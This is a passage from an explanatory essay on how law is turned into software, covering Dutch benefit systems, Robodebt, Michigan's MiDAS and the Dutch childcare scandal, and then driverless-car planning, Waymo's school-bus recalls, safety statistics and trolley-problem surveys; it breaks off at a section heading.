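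Discretion had moved from officials to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who turned the law into software. They had to decide what counted as income, what a vague term meant and which agency's records to use. The designers of the student finance system, for instance, built in their own reading of the rules on travel expenses, which an administrative court later rejected. A designer's misreading affects every applicant in the country until somebody notices, rather than only the people who come to one official's desk.

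For this reason, Bovens and Zouridis wanted parliament to review the software for a new law and wanted agencies to publish their decision trees. They also recommended hardship clauses, which let an official depart from a rule when following it would be plainly unjust.

### Why if/then laws came first

Grants and fines were easy to automate because the laws behind them had an if/then structure. Suppose a statute sets a student's grant at €300 a month if the parents earn less than €30,000 and the student lives away from home. A programmer can turn this into code almost word for word. But suppose the statute also lets the agency raise a grant where this is reasonable, given the student's circumstances and the interests of other applicants. It then leaves an official to weigh these interests and doesn't specify how. To automate that decision, the programmer has to invent a rule, such as €50 extra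 for each dependent child, and so settles a question that the legislature left open.

Size and central control also helped agencies automate. An agency with thousands of staff doing the same task saves more by using one system than a hundred independent offices would. Once the system is running, its managers have a reason to ask for laws that suit it, and those laws make further automation easier.

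Even so, few laws consist entirely of if/then rules, and software usually decides the easy cases and passes the rest to people. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) gives figures for two Dutch schemes. In 2014 the computer decided 77 per cent of child benefit cases. Officials decided the rest, mostly because a parent or child had links abroad or the system had marked the case as a possible fraud. The computer also decided about 90 per cent of the 11 million income tax returns that citizens filed each year. It selected the remaining 1.1 million or so for officials by applying rules about the risk of fraud.

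Their chapter revises the earlier account in two ways, the first of which concerns links between agencies. When a Dutch child is born, the municipality registers the birth, the registry informs the benefit agency, and that agency's computer prepares an application for the parents to check. The agency sends its decision to another agency, whose computers start work on a means-tested supplement. The tax office's figure for a person's income also goes into a national database that other agencies use. Someone can therefore lose a benefit because an employer's payroll department made a wrong entry, even if the agency responsible for the benefit made no mistake. Such errors are hard to correct. In the systems Zouridis and colleagues describe, staff could not delete a withdrawn decision once the system had stored it as data. They could only attach a note that it was wrong.

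The other revision concerns who has discretion. At the agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of developers works in a separate building and proposes a steady stream of minor changes. Data analysts at the tax office look for patterns that might indicate fraud, and so influence whom the inspectors visit. A minister or senior manager has to approve what either group proposes, so formal authority has not moved. However, a Dutch parliamentary inquiry found that politicians had limited control over government IT projects. Front-line officials also keep some discretion, because they can influence a result by how they enter the facts.

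### Citron's objection

American law gives people two main protections against an agency. It normally has to announce a general rule and let the public comment, and when it decides an individual's case, it has to give notice and a chance to be heard. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron argues that benefit software makes rules and decides cases at the same time, without either protection. Programmers who turn a regulation into software routinely change what it requires, often without intending to. Because the altered version applies to everyone in the scheme, it is in effect a new policy, which the public had no chance to comment on and the programmers had no authority to make.

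Colorado's benefits system asked people applying for food assistance whether they were beggars, although no law or official guidance used that word (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024, *Code-ifying the Law*).

Citron gives several reasons why hearings often fail to catch such mistakes. Some systems keep no record of the facts and rules behind each step. Hearing officers tend to assume that the computer is right. An expert could examine the software and show the error, but American courts decide how much procedure a person is owed partly by comparing its cost with its benefit. Suppose the expert would cost $50,000 and the claimant has lost $2,000. A court looking only at this case will refuse the expert, even if the same error has cost 10,000 other people $2,000 each, or $20 million altogether.

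Citron also writes that automation leads agencies to prefer rules that are easy to program, even when there are good reasons for more flexible ones. A website coordinator for legal aid in Massachusetts told her that IT specialists had talked officials there out of benefit policies that would have been expensive to automate.

One reply is that agencies never made all their policy in public. American law exempts interpretative rules and general policy statements from the usual procedures, and the Dutch officials did not publish their views on sewing. Citron's comparison therefore makes the old system look slightly better than it was. But claimants' lawyers can read an official manual if they can get hold of it, and an official can depart from it when a case is unusual. A program repeats its error every time, and the staff who send out the letters may not know that it differs from the law. *The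 Automated Administrative State*, which Citron wrote with Ryan Calo in 2020, says that wrong rules in benefit software result more often from mistakes or inattention than from intent. It names cost-cutting as a main reason why agencies automated.

### A speed limit in 52 versions

A speed limit should be one of the easiest laws to put into software unchanged. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, a paper presented at Stanford Law School in April 2013, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). They fitted a car with a sensor that recorded its speed during an hour-long commute. They then asked 52 programmers, each working alone, to write a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog.

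The programmers worked in three groups. One was told to enforce the letter of the law, another to enforce its intent, and the third received a detailed specification that had been through legal review. All three had the same speed readings and limits, yet their programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit. Programs written to the letter of the law issued roughly 500 tickets on average, and those written to its intent issued fewer than two. The specification narrowed the differences without removing them.

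Much of the spread came from how programmers counted offences, a question that traffic law had never needed to settle. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) explains that an officer with a speed gun cannot follow a car continuously, whereas a sensor can supply an unbroken stream of readings. If a driver does 52 km/h in a 50 zone for three minutes and a sensor takes a reading every second, three programmers could reach different counts and each claim to have enforced the limit. One counts 180 offences, another counts the whole stretch as one, and a third allows a margin of 3 km/h and counts none. If the driver drops to 49 for a second halfway through, the second programmer must also decide whether that makes two offences.

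A government would be unlikely to send a commuter 500 tickets, and programmers on a real project could ask someone what was wanted. The experiment measured how much even a simple law leaves open to interpretation, and did not predict what an agency would do. The choices remained even with the specification, but its writers made many of them before the programmers started.

Many scholars have recommended including lawyers on programming teams to help with such choices. Escher and colleagues tested this by giving fifteen teams an excerpt from American bankruptcy law and asking each to build a tool that would tell members of the public how the law applied to them. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and the other six paired a computer scientist with a law student. The researchers recorded over 100 hours of work. Most of the tools gave wrong advice and made the law look stricter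 than it was, even when a law student had helped build them, and the teams did not notice their errors.

The sample was small and the participants were students working to a short deadline, so the error rate should not be applied to professional software. How the mixed teams failed is more informative. The computer scientists looked for fixed rules in the text, the lawyers were used to considering its purpose and context, and neither group could explain well to the other what was missing. The excerpt contained both precise and open-ended provisions, as most statutes do.

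### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic to estimate what people on unemployment benefit had earned. The government pays the benefit fortnightly and reduces it according to the person's earnings in that fortnight, but the tax office holds a figure for each person's earnings over the whole year. Staff at the human services department had long compared the two sets of records and followed up discrepancies, for example by asking an employer for payroll details. The department tested a cheaper method from 2015 and automated it in 2016. The software divided the annual figure by 26, treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight, and prompted the person to prove otherwise.

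Take someone who earns A$13,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the year, or A$1,000 each fortnight, without claiming anything. She then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefit with no pay. She reports zero earnings every time, which is correct. The software reads her year as:

A$13,000 / 26 = A$500 in each fortnight

It now looks as if she concealed A$500 a fortnight while on benefit. Under the 2016 rules, the first A$104 of fortnightly earnings did not affect the payment. Each dollar between A$104 and A$254 reduced it by 50 cents, and each dollar above A$254 reduced it by 60 cents. Earnings of A$500 would therefore have cut her benefit by A$75 plus A$147.60, or A$222.60. Over 13 fortnights this comes to a debt of A$2,893.80, although she owed nothing. The department could also add a 10 per cent recovery fee.

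Averaging works only for people whose earnings hardly vary, but many people on benefits have casual or seasonal work. They had to find payslips, sometimes several years old. If they did not reply, perhaps because the letter had gone to an old address, the software used the average. The department had previously followed up about 20,000 cases a year, and at its busiest the new scheme sent about that many letters in a week.

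The important change, which did not require artificial intelligence, was the removal of the official who would have asked when the money was earned. The law required the department to know what a person had earned in a particular fortnight, and the scheme used an estimate instead. Citron had described something similar eight years before, but here senior officials and ministers chose the method, rather than programmers arriving at it by accident.

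Her doubts about individual appeals also proved justified. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that the department could not establish a debt by averaging alone. The department neither challenged his rulings in court nor changed the scheme. It kept relying on averages alone until November 2019, when it was about to lose a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato. The government had taken her tax refund to pay a debt she did not owe.

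A federal judge, Bernard Murphy, later said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this. In 2020 it agreed to refund the money, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million to settle a class action.

In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Lawyers at the social services department had advised in 2014 that the plan would need new legislation, but the proposal to cabinet said it would not. The commission found that Scott Morrison, the minister responsible at the time and later prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled, which he denies. It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for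 debts. In September 2025, after lawyers had used the commission's evidence to reopen the class action, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

Escher and colleagues cite research that blames the hasty design on a wish to look tough on welfare and save money. This fits the commission's account. It also limits what better programming could have achieved, because code that followed the law exactly would have shown that most of the expected savings did not exist.

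### MiDAS and the intent to defraud

The unemployment agency in the US state of Michigan introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. Like Robodebt, it calculated debts, but it also decided whether people had lied. Michigan law distinguishes between claimants who receive too much by mistake and those who deliberately give false information. Someone who made a mistake may have to repay the money. Someone guilty of fraud could at that time also face a penalty of four times the amount, so a $1,000 overpayment could become a demand for $5,000, plus interest.

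Deciding what someone intended takes judgement. A person might fail to report earnings because he is dishonest, because he misread the form, or because his employer sent in the wrong dates. Officials used to ask questions and decide whether they believed the answers, but MiDAS replaced this with a sequence of steps.

The software first compared the claim with employers' wage reports. These were quarterly, and the software could spread a quarter's pay evenly over its 13 weeks. If someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks and then lost his job, the system treated him as earning $500 a week for all 13, including the eight in which he had no work. As in Australia, an honest claim then appeared to contradict the record.

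Next the system sent claimants a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits, with a list of answers to choose from. Some answers led to a finding of fraud, as did failing to reply within ten days. But many questionnaires concerned old claims and went to online accounts that people had stopped using when they found work, so claimants who never saw the questions were treated as if they had no defence. Some people first learned of the accusation when the state took money from their wages or tax refunds.

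A mismatch between two records does not show that the claimant's version is false, and even if it is false, he may not have meant to deceive. No official had to establish either point, because the designers had already decided what the mismatch and his silence would mean.

In 2017 the agency published a review of nearly 63,000 fraud findings made between October 2013 and August 2015, when it stopped the fully automatic procedure:

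| How the finding was made | Findings reviewed | Share found to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

About 44,000 accusations, or seven in ten, were wrong. An earlier review of 22,427 automatic findings had put the error rate at 93 per cent.

These figures give the share of fraud findings that were wrong. The share of all claimants who were wrongly accused was much smaller. Adding a person may not be what halved the error rate, because the agency did not assign cases at random, and those that reached its staff may have differed from the others. Staff probably caught some of the mistakes, but they also confirmed, or helped to make, nearly 10,000 false accusations. That is a reason to doubt that a legal duty of human review is enough.

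Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people who had lost property in this way could sue the state for damages under its constitution. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement the same year.

### Rules that nobody wrote

People wrote the rules for Robodebt and decided what MiDAS would infer when a claimant did not reply. In other systems, including the newer content filters, the rules come from labelled examples. A fraud model, for instance, is trained on past cases marked "fraud" or "no fraud". A learning program adjusts a large set of numerical weights until the model's predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The finished model then gives each new case a score.

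Machine learning is useful where nobody can state the rule. French tax law, for example, requires homeowners to declare swimming pools, which raise a house's taxable value, but no official could list the pixel patterns that show a pool in an aerial photograph. From 2021 the tax authorities tried a model trained to recognise pools, and by 2024 it had reportedly helped to find more than 120,000 undeclared ones. It also made mistakes, such as taking solar panels for pools, and press reports gave an error rate of 30 per cent. Anyone can settle a dispute over whether a pool exists by looking in the garden.

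A dispute about a fraud score is harder to settle, because a score is only an estimate and the labels behind it may be poor. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 claimants, 20 of them cheating. Inspectors distrust the first district and check 200 people there, but 50 in the second. If they choose people at random within each district and detect every cheat they check, they will find about four in the first and one in the second. If the developers label everyone else as honest, their data will show four times as much fraud in the first district. Inspectors who follow a model trained on this data will return to that district, and what they find will seem to confirm the model's predictions. Risk scores that courts use for defendants have the same problem, because arrest records partly reflect where the police have been.

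The Dutch tax authorities used software to estimate the risk of fraud among parents who received childcare benefits. People with a second nationality and single mothers were more likely to come under suspicion. The consequences were severe partly because the law could require a family to repay everything it had received, even for an unintentional error. A fairer model would have changed who came under suspicion but would not have reduced this penalty. Thousands of families fell into debt, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021.

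Hand-written rules and learned models also go wrong in different ways. Albiston, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop*, contrast payroll tax software with self-driving cars. Tax law is ambiguous and keeps changing, but an expert can tell programmers what a provision means so that they can code it. Engineers cannot always predict what a learned system will do in a new situation, and they have no comparable list of provisions to check. Anyone who knew that Robodebt divided by 26 could use simple arithmetic to show why it was wrong, but a critic of a learned model usually has to test it from outside, as Pan and Xu did with the Chinese chatbots.

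This advantage of written rules is smaller in practice than in principle. Zouridis and colleagues found that the rules in the Dutch child benefit and tax systems were almost impossible to trace, even for IT experts, because staff had been adding to old programs for years. Secrecy can have the same effect. Dutch agencies used System Risk Indication, which combined files from several public bodies, to identify people who might be committing fraud. When campaigners took the state to court, its lawyers said the system only compared data using a simple decision tree and did not learn. The judges could not check this because the state had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators. In February 2020 the court, in The Hague, ruled that the legislation behind the system violated the right to privacy.

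## How does a driverless car choose what to do?

A driverless car chooses what to do using the same two kinds of software that agencies use: rules that engineers wrote and models that they trained on examples. An agency can set a difficult case aside for an official, but a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 14 metres every second and has to keep choosing what to do as it moves.

How much the software decides depends on the level of automation. SAE International, an engineering body, defines six levels. At Level 0 a person does all the driving, perhaps with warnings from the car. Level 1 software handles either steering or speed. Level 2 software, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), handles both. At both of these levels the person has to watch the road the whole time. At Level 3 the software drives under stated conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, and the person may look away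 but must take over on request. A Level 4 car drives only in certain areas or conditions, but it never needs a person to take over. If something fails, it should stop safely by itself. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs Level 4 taxis in several American cities. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere a person can, but nobody has built one.

### From sensors to a path

Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply the data. Trained models turn the data into a list of objects, each with a type, position, size and speed, and the software works out the car's position by comparing what the sensors detect with a detailed map. The software then estimates several possible futures for each object and how likely they are. For example, it might give a pedestrian at the kerb an 80 per cent chance of waiting and a 20 per cent chance of stepping out. The planner, the part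 of the software that chooses a path, generates many candidate paths for the next few seconds, scores them and picks the best. Another program turns that path into steering and braking. The cycle repeats a fraction of a second later, so the car follows only the beginning of each plan.

Errors pass down this chain. If the software mistakes a paused cyclist for a parked motorbike, it will predict that he stays where he is, and the planner may then leave him too little room even though the planner itself is working correctly.

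Many planners score a path by adding up weighted costs. Suppose a delivery van has stopped in the car's lane, on a two-way street with a solid line down the middle. The car can wait, squeeze past inside its lane with 40 cm to spare, or cross the line and leave a wider gap. Each path gets penalty points for collision risk, rule-breaking, delay (one point for every five seconds) and discomfort. The planner multiplies the points by weights that the developers chose, and the lowest total wins. All the numbers here are invented:

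| Path | Collision risk (×10) | Rule-breaking (×6) | Delay (×3) | Discomfort (×1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 38 |
| Squeeze past | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 67 |
| Cross the line | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 55 |

With the original weights, the car waits. If the developers cut the weight on rule-breaking from 6 to 2, the penalty for crossing the line falls to 35 and the car crosses. It would also cross if passengers complained about slow journeys and the developers raised the weight on delay from 3 to 6. Waiting would then carry a penalty of 65 and crossing a penalty of 58, so the car would break a traffic rule although nobody had decided that the rule mattered less. Even with the original weights, the car would cross once the expected wait reached 75 seconds.

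The collision score itself involves judgements, because it combines the chance of a crash with how bad the crash would be and for whom. How to weigh one person's risk against another's is a moral question. Developers can also rule out some trade-offs by discarding any path that comes too close to a pedestrian, however much time it would save, but they have to choose the minimum distance, such as half a metre.

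### Driving without written rules

In *end-to-end* driving, a single trained model replaces most of this chain. It takes in sensor data and outputs either a path or direct steering and braking commands. Developers train it on recordings of people driving, and often then reward it for driving well in simulation. The British company Wayve builds its system this way, and Tesla switched to the method in 2024. End-to-end driving suits situations engineers never thought to describe, such as a marching band at a junction, and avoids the errors caused when one hand-built stage passes a crude summary to the next.

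It also makes it hard to say which rule the car followed. With the planner in the table, an engineer can look up the scores, see that delay outweighed the solid line, and rerun the scene with another weight. An end-to-end model has learned weights too, but there may be millions or billions of them, and none stands for "solid line". Investigators can still delete the line from a simulated copy of the scene, and if the car takes the same path, the line probably made no difference. This test can show what influenced the path, but it does not give investigators a rule to compare with the highway code.

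In 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because their software let them roll slowly through some junctions where the law requires a full stop. Engineers had written that feature, so they could switch it off. Many human drivers also roll through stop signs, and a model trained on their driving will copy them unless its developers pick out the careful examples. Nobody has written this learned behaviour into the software, so to remove it developers have to change the training and then test whether the change worked.

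In practice, the two designs are less distinct. Cars with a hand-built planner usually rely on trained models for perception and prediction, and some developers of end-to-end systems add a separate program that checks each proposed path against written limits. The most discussed set of these limits comes from Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems.

### How much distance is safe?

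Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). It defines the least distance that a car should keep from the car in front:

d = v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

Here d is the distance, v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f is the speed of the front car. The rear car's response time is ρ, and a is its maximum possible acceleration during that time. Once it responds, it brakes at a rate of at least b_min, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most b_max.

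The formula describes a bad case. The front car brakes as hard as it can. For a moment the rear car has not responded and may even be speeding up, and the first two terms give the distance it covers in that time. By then its speed is v_r + ρ·a, and the third term is the distance it needs to stop from there. The last term is the front car's stopping distance, which the formula subtracts because the front car also moves forward before it stops. (If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.)

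Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, with a response time of 0.5 s, an acceleration of 2 m/s², a b_min of 4 m/s² and a b_max of 8 m/s²:

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.4 m

If the developers assume that the front car will brake at no more than 6 m/s², the last term rises to 33.3 and d falls to 32.0 m. The road and the cars are the same, so d changes only because of the assumption about the other driver.

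If that driver brakes at 8 m/s², and the rear car responds as slowly and brakes as gently as the formula allows, it will hit the front car at about 29 km/h. Assuming the harder braking would prevent this collision, but it requires a larger gap, which reduces the number of cars a lane can carry. At 72 km/h, a lane of five-metre cars carries roughly 1,590 cars an hour with gaps of 40.4 m and about 1,940 with gaps of 32.0 m. Other drivers also tend to move into a large gap, and the car then has to drop back to open another. Even 8 m/s² is not the worst case, since a car with good tyres on a dry road can brake harder. Whoever picks b_max is deciding how rare an emergency stop must be before the car may ignore it, which is a judgement about acceptable risk. A 2022 industry standard, IEEE 2846, lists the kinds of assumption a developer has to make about other road users but does not set their values.

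The model also cannot prevent every crash, though its name might suggest otherwise. A car that follows all its rules should not cause a crash if the assumptions hold and the sensors are right, but somebody else can still drive into it.

### When should a car break a rule?

Drivers usually pass a stopped van without thinking much about it. In Britain, the Highway Code allows a driver to cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear. Where a code contains no such exception, drivers cross anyway and the police mostly leave them alone. A developer cannot rely on that tolerance in quite the same way, because an exception written into the software applies to thousands of cars.

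The case for crossing the line is strongest when doing so serves the purpose of the rule. Highway authorities paint solid lines where drivers cannot see far enough to overtake safely, and passing a stationary van takes much less road than overtaking a moving one. If the car needs six seconds on the wrong side at 5 m/s, it will travel 30 metres while an oncoming car at 50 km/h travels 83. The software should therefore let the car cross only if the sensors can detect at least 113 metres of clear road, plus a margin. The software also has to judge whether the van is making a delivery or waiting in a queue, which no exception in the code can settle.

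In 2018 the law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland asked the public whether an automated vehicle should ever mount the pavement to let a fire engine through, exceed the speed limit, or edge forward through pedestrians who are blocking its way. A ban on breaking rules would sometimes leave the fire engine stuck. But if vehicles could break rules whenever "necessary", the companies behind them would decide what counts as necessary, and they have a commercial interest in short journeys.

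Andrea Censi and colleagues describe a way to make such priorities explicit in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). A rulebook ranks rules, for instance by putting "do not hit people" above "stay on your side of the line", and that above "keep moving". When no path satisfies every rule, the planner picks one that breaks only lower-ranked rules, so it never puts a pedestrian in more danger to save time. A ranking is easier to inspect than a set of weights. But with this ranking, the car would wait behind a broken-down van all day, and if "keep moving" ranked above "stay on your side of the line", it would cross the line to save two seconds. To avoid both, the developers have to add a rule such as "do not wait more than a minute", which again relies on a number that no legislature chose.

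Rules have to be exact before software can rank them or check whether a car follows them. In 2017, Albert Rizaldi, Matthias Althoff and colleagues translated German overtaking rules into formal logic. They used a theorem prover, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to check that their monitoring software applied the rules correctly. In 2020, Sebastian Maierhofer and colleagues translated motorway rules into temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. Developers can use such formulas to find violations in recorded drives or to reject a path before the car takes it.

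The American rule on school buses seems easy to write in this form. A first attempt might be:

always (bus signals on → car stays stopped until signals off)

But a car that is two metres from the bus when the lights start to flash cannot stop in time, so the drafter has to add an exception and choose a reaction time and braking rate for it, as for a yellow light. Vaguer duties are harder to turn into precise rules. German law, for example, tells drivers to stay far enough back to stop if the car ahead brakes suddenly. To check this, researchers use a safe-distance formula much like Mobileye's, and they also have to assume how hard the other driver can brake.

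A checker can only use what the sensors report. If the software misses the flashing lights, it treats "bus signals on" as false, and the car can drive past the bus without violating the formula.

### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

All fifty American states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around one, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation the next month.

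More cases came from Texas, where the buses carry cameras. In a letter of 20 November, Austin ISD (2025), the city's school district, told Waymo that its cars had illegally passed 19 buses since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. One car had driven on while a pupil who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five of the violations came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

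Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 cars in December and described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had features that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release on 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the way. The remedy stopped the software from ranking "do not impede" above "stay stopped for the bus".

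This was much like the invented planner in the table, where changing one part of the calculation altered how the car treated a rule nobody had meant to touch. Both aims were reasonable, but the software ranked them wrongly in a situation its developers had not foreseen. Waymo's engineers traced the cause within weeks, which would have been harder if the car had contained no separate predictions and priorities to examine.

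Waymo reported 12 citations and no collisions from this fault, and said that every affected car had the new software by 17 November. But the violations continued. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* describes a four-hour test with seven school buses that December, and puts the Austin total at 24 by mid-January. Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations by then.

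At least one of the later cases had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident on 12 January 2026, when an empty Waymo car came towards a bus that was picking up pupils. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during that stop. The Waymo software's priorities may have been correct, since it was acting on a person's wrong answer.

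As those five vehicles suggest, people break this law constantly. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, the district had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles of all kinds by mid-January, compared with 24 for Waymo. These totals do not show who drives better around buses, because they leave out how many stopped buses each group met. According to the same report, though, about 98 per cent of those cited in the first semester did not get a second citation. A fine seems to teach most drivers, or at least to make them careful, whereas Waymo's cars share their software and kept repeating the offence until engineers found each cause. When a correction works, it works for the whole fleet at once.

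Another Waymo car passed an Austin bus on 25 March, and the NTSB added the incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, since most of the known incidents happened after the remedy was supposedly complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

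A similar fault in ranking may have led to another recall. In April and May 2026 Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, and on a single day seven of them drove between the cones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 cars, says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. Waymo changed the priorities in June, but three cars drove into another construction zone in November, and California then barred the company from its freeways, as Kelety reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).

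### Do the cars crash less than people?

When CBS News asked about the school buses, Waymo pointed to its overall safety record. That record is good, but it is based on crash statistics, which don't include a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone.

Researchers at Waymo wrote the main peer-reviewed comparisons. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues published the first large one in 2024. It covered 7.1 million miles without a person at the wheel and compared Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities:

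| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.6 | 2.8 | 80% lower |
| Reported to the police | 2.1 | 4.7 | 55% lower |

The injury rate of 0.6 per million miles is based on about four crashes, so the team's next paper, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, matters more. It covers 56.7 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and divides the crashes into eleven types. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96 per cent less frequent than for human drivers. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92 per cent less frequent, and those that injured cyclists were 82 per cent less frequent. Crashes with serious injuries were also much rarer, but there were too few to measure the difference precisely.

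Company authorship and the human benchmark are both reasons for caution. People often do not report minor crashes, whereas federal rules require Waymo to report its own. The researchers correct for this by raising the human figure, but if they raise it too far, Waymo will look safer than it is. Waymo's smaller advantage in police-reported crashes is probably the more cautious estimate.

Insurance claims provide a partial check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars led to 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so newer brakes and sensors alone do not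 explain the gap.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) allows another check, without mileage figures, by looking at the mix of crashes that driverless cars from all companies have had. If junction crashes fall by more than crashes in general, they must make up a smaller share of the total. Suppose 25 of every 100 human crashes happen at junctions. A fleet that cut those by 96 per cent and all crashes by 80 per cent would have 1 junction crash out of 20, or 5 per cent. The actual mix shifts in the direction that Waymo's results imply, although it doesn't show how often the cars crash.

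This evidence does not yet show much about deaths. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at between 1.1 and 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be expected to have less than one fatal crash over the 56.7 million miles of the 2025 study, and about two over the 170.7 million that Waymo had driven by the end of that year. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was safer than people. Any death would increase the distance needed. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for Waymo's taxis because it includes fast country roads, where they do not run.

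The studies are also limited to where and how the cars drove. Waymo did not open freeways to the public until November 2025, so the 56.7 million miles provide little evidence of how its cars behave around freeway roadworks. Software releases can also change how the cars behave, as the August 2025 release did. Within these limits, the evidence is fairly strong that Waymo's taxis injure fewer people per mile on city streets than human drivers do. It does not show that other companies' cars are as safe.

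We also can't tell from an average over millions of miles whether the car drove well in a particular case. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Blad reports that, according to Waymo, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, based on the company's model. That may well be true of a driver who was also doing 17 mph, but a careful driver who saw a double-parked car, a crossing guard and other children outside a school might already have been going more slowly. NHTSA is investigating how the car was meant to behave near a school at the start of the day, including what speed it should have chosen.

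## Whose moral views should govern how a car spreads risk?

When developers decide how a car should weigh the risks of a path, they are deciding how much danger each person on the road should bear. Public debate about that decision started from a starker case, the trolley problem, which the British philosopher Philippa Foot described in 1967. The driver of a runaway tram can stay on course and kill five workers or steer onto another track and kill one. With driverless cars, the developers have to choose in advance for every car they build, and one of the people who may die is the passenger, who can refuse to buy the car.

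### A car for other people

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reported six online surveys of Americans. In the first, 76 per cent of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Only 23 per cent favoured the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian. Approval weakened, but did not disappear, when people imagined a relative in the car with them.

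Respondents wanted other people to drive cars that would sacrifice their passengers, but were less keen to own one themselves. On a scale up to 100, the median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice the respondent and a relative was 19, compared with 50 for one that protected its passengers at all costs.

Governments often deal with this kind of free-riding by requiring everyone to contribute, as when schools require vaccinations. But average agreement with a law requiring cars to sacrifice their passengers was only about 40 out of 100, even when this would save ten people. In another survey, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car fell from 59 to 21 out of 100 if the government regulated whether it would sacrifice its passengers. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such a law could therefore lead to more deaths by delaying the adoption of driverless cars. Suppose the cars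 would save 1,000 lives a year, and the law would save ten more a year. If the law delayed the cars by one year, it would take a century to make up for the lives lost.

The participants, who earned 25 cents each, were not a representative sample, and hardly any of them can have ridden in a driverless car in 2015. Their reluctance to buy also matters less for robotaxis, because passengers pay only for a ride and the company chooses the software. Behaviour gives some support to the moral preference itself. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017), people driving a virtual car generally spared the greater number.

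### Forty million decisions

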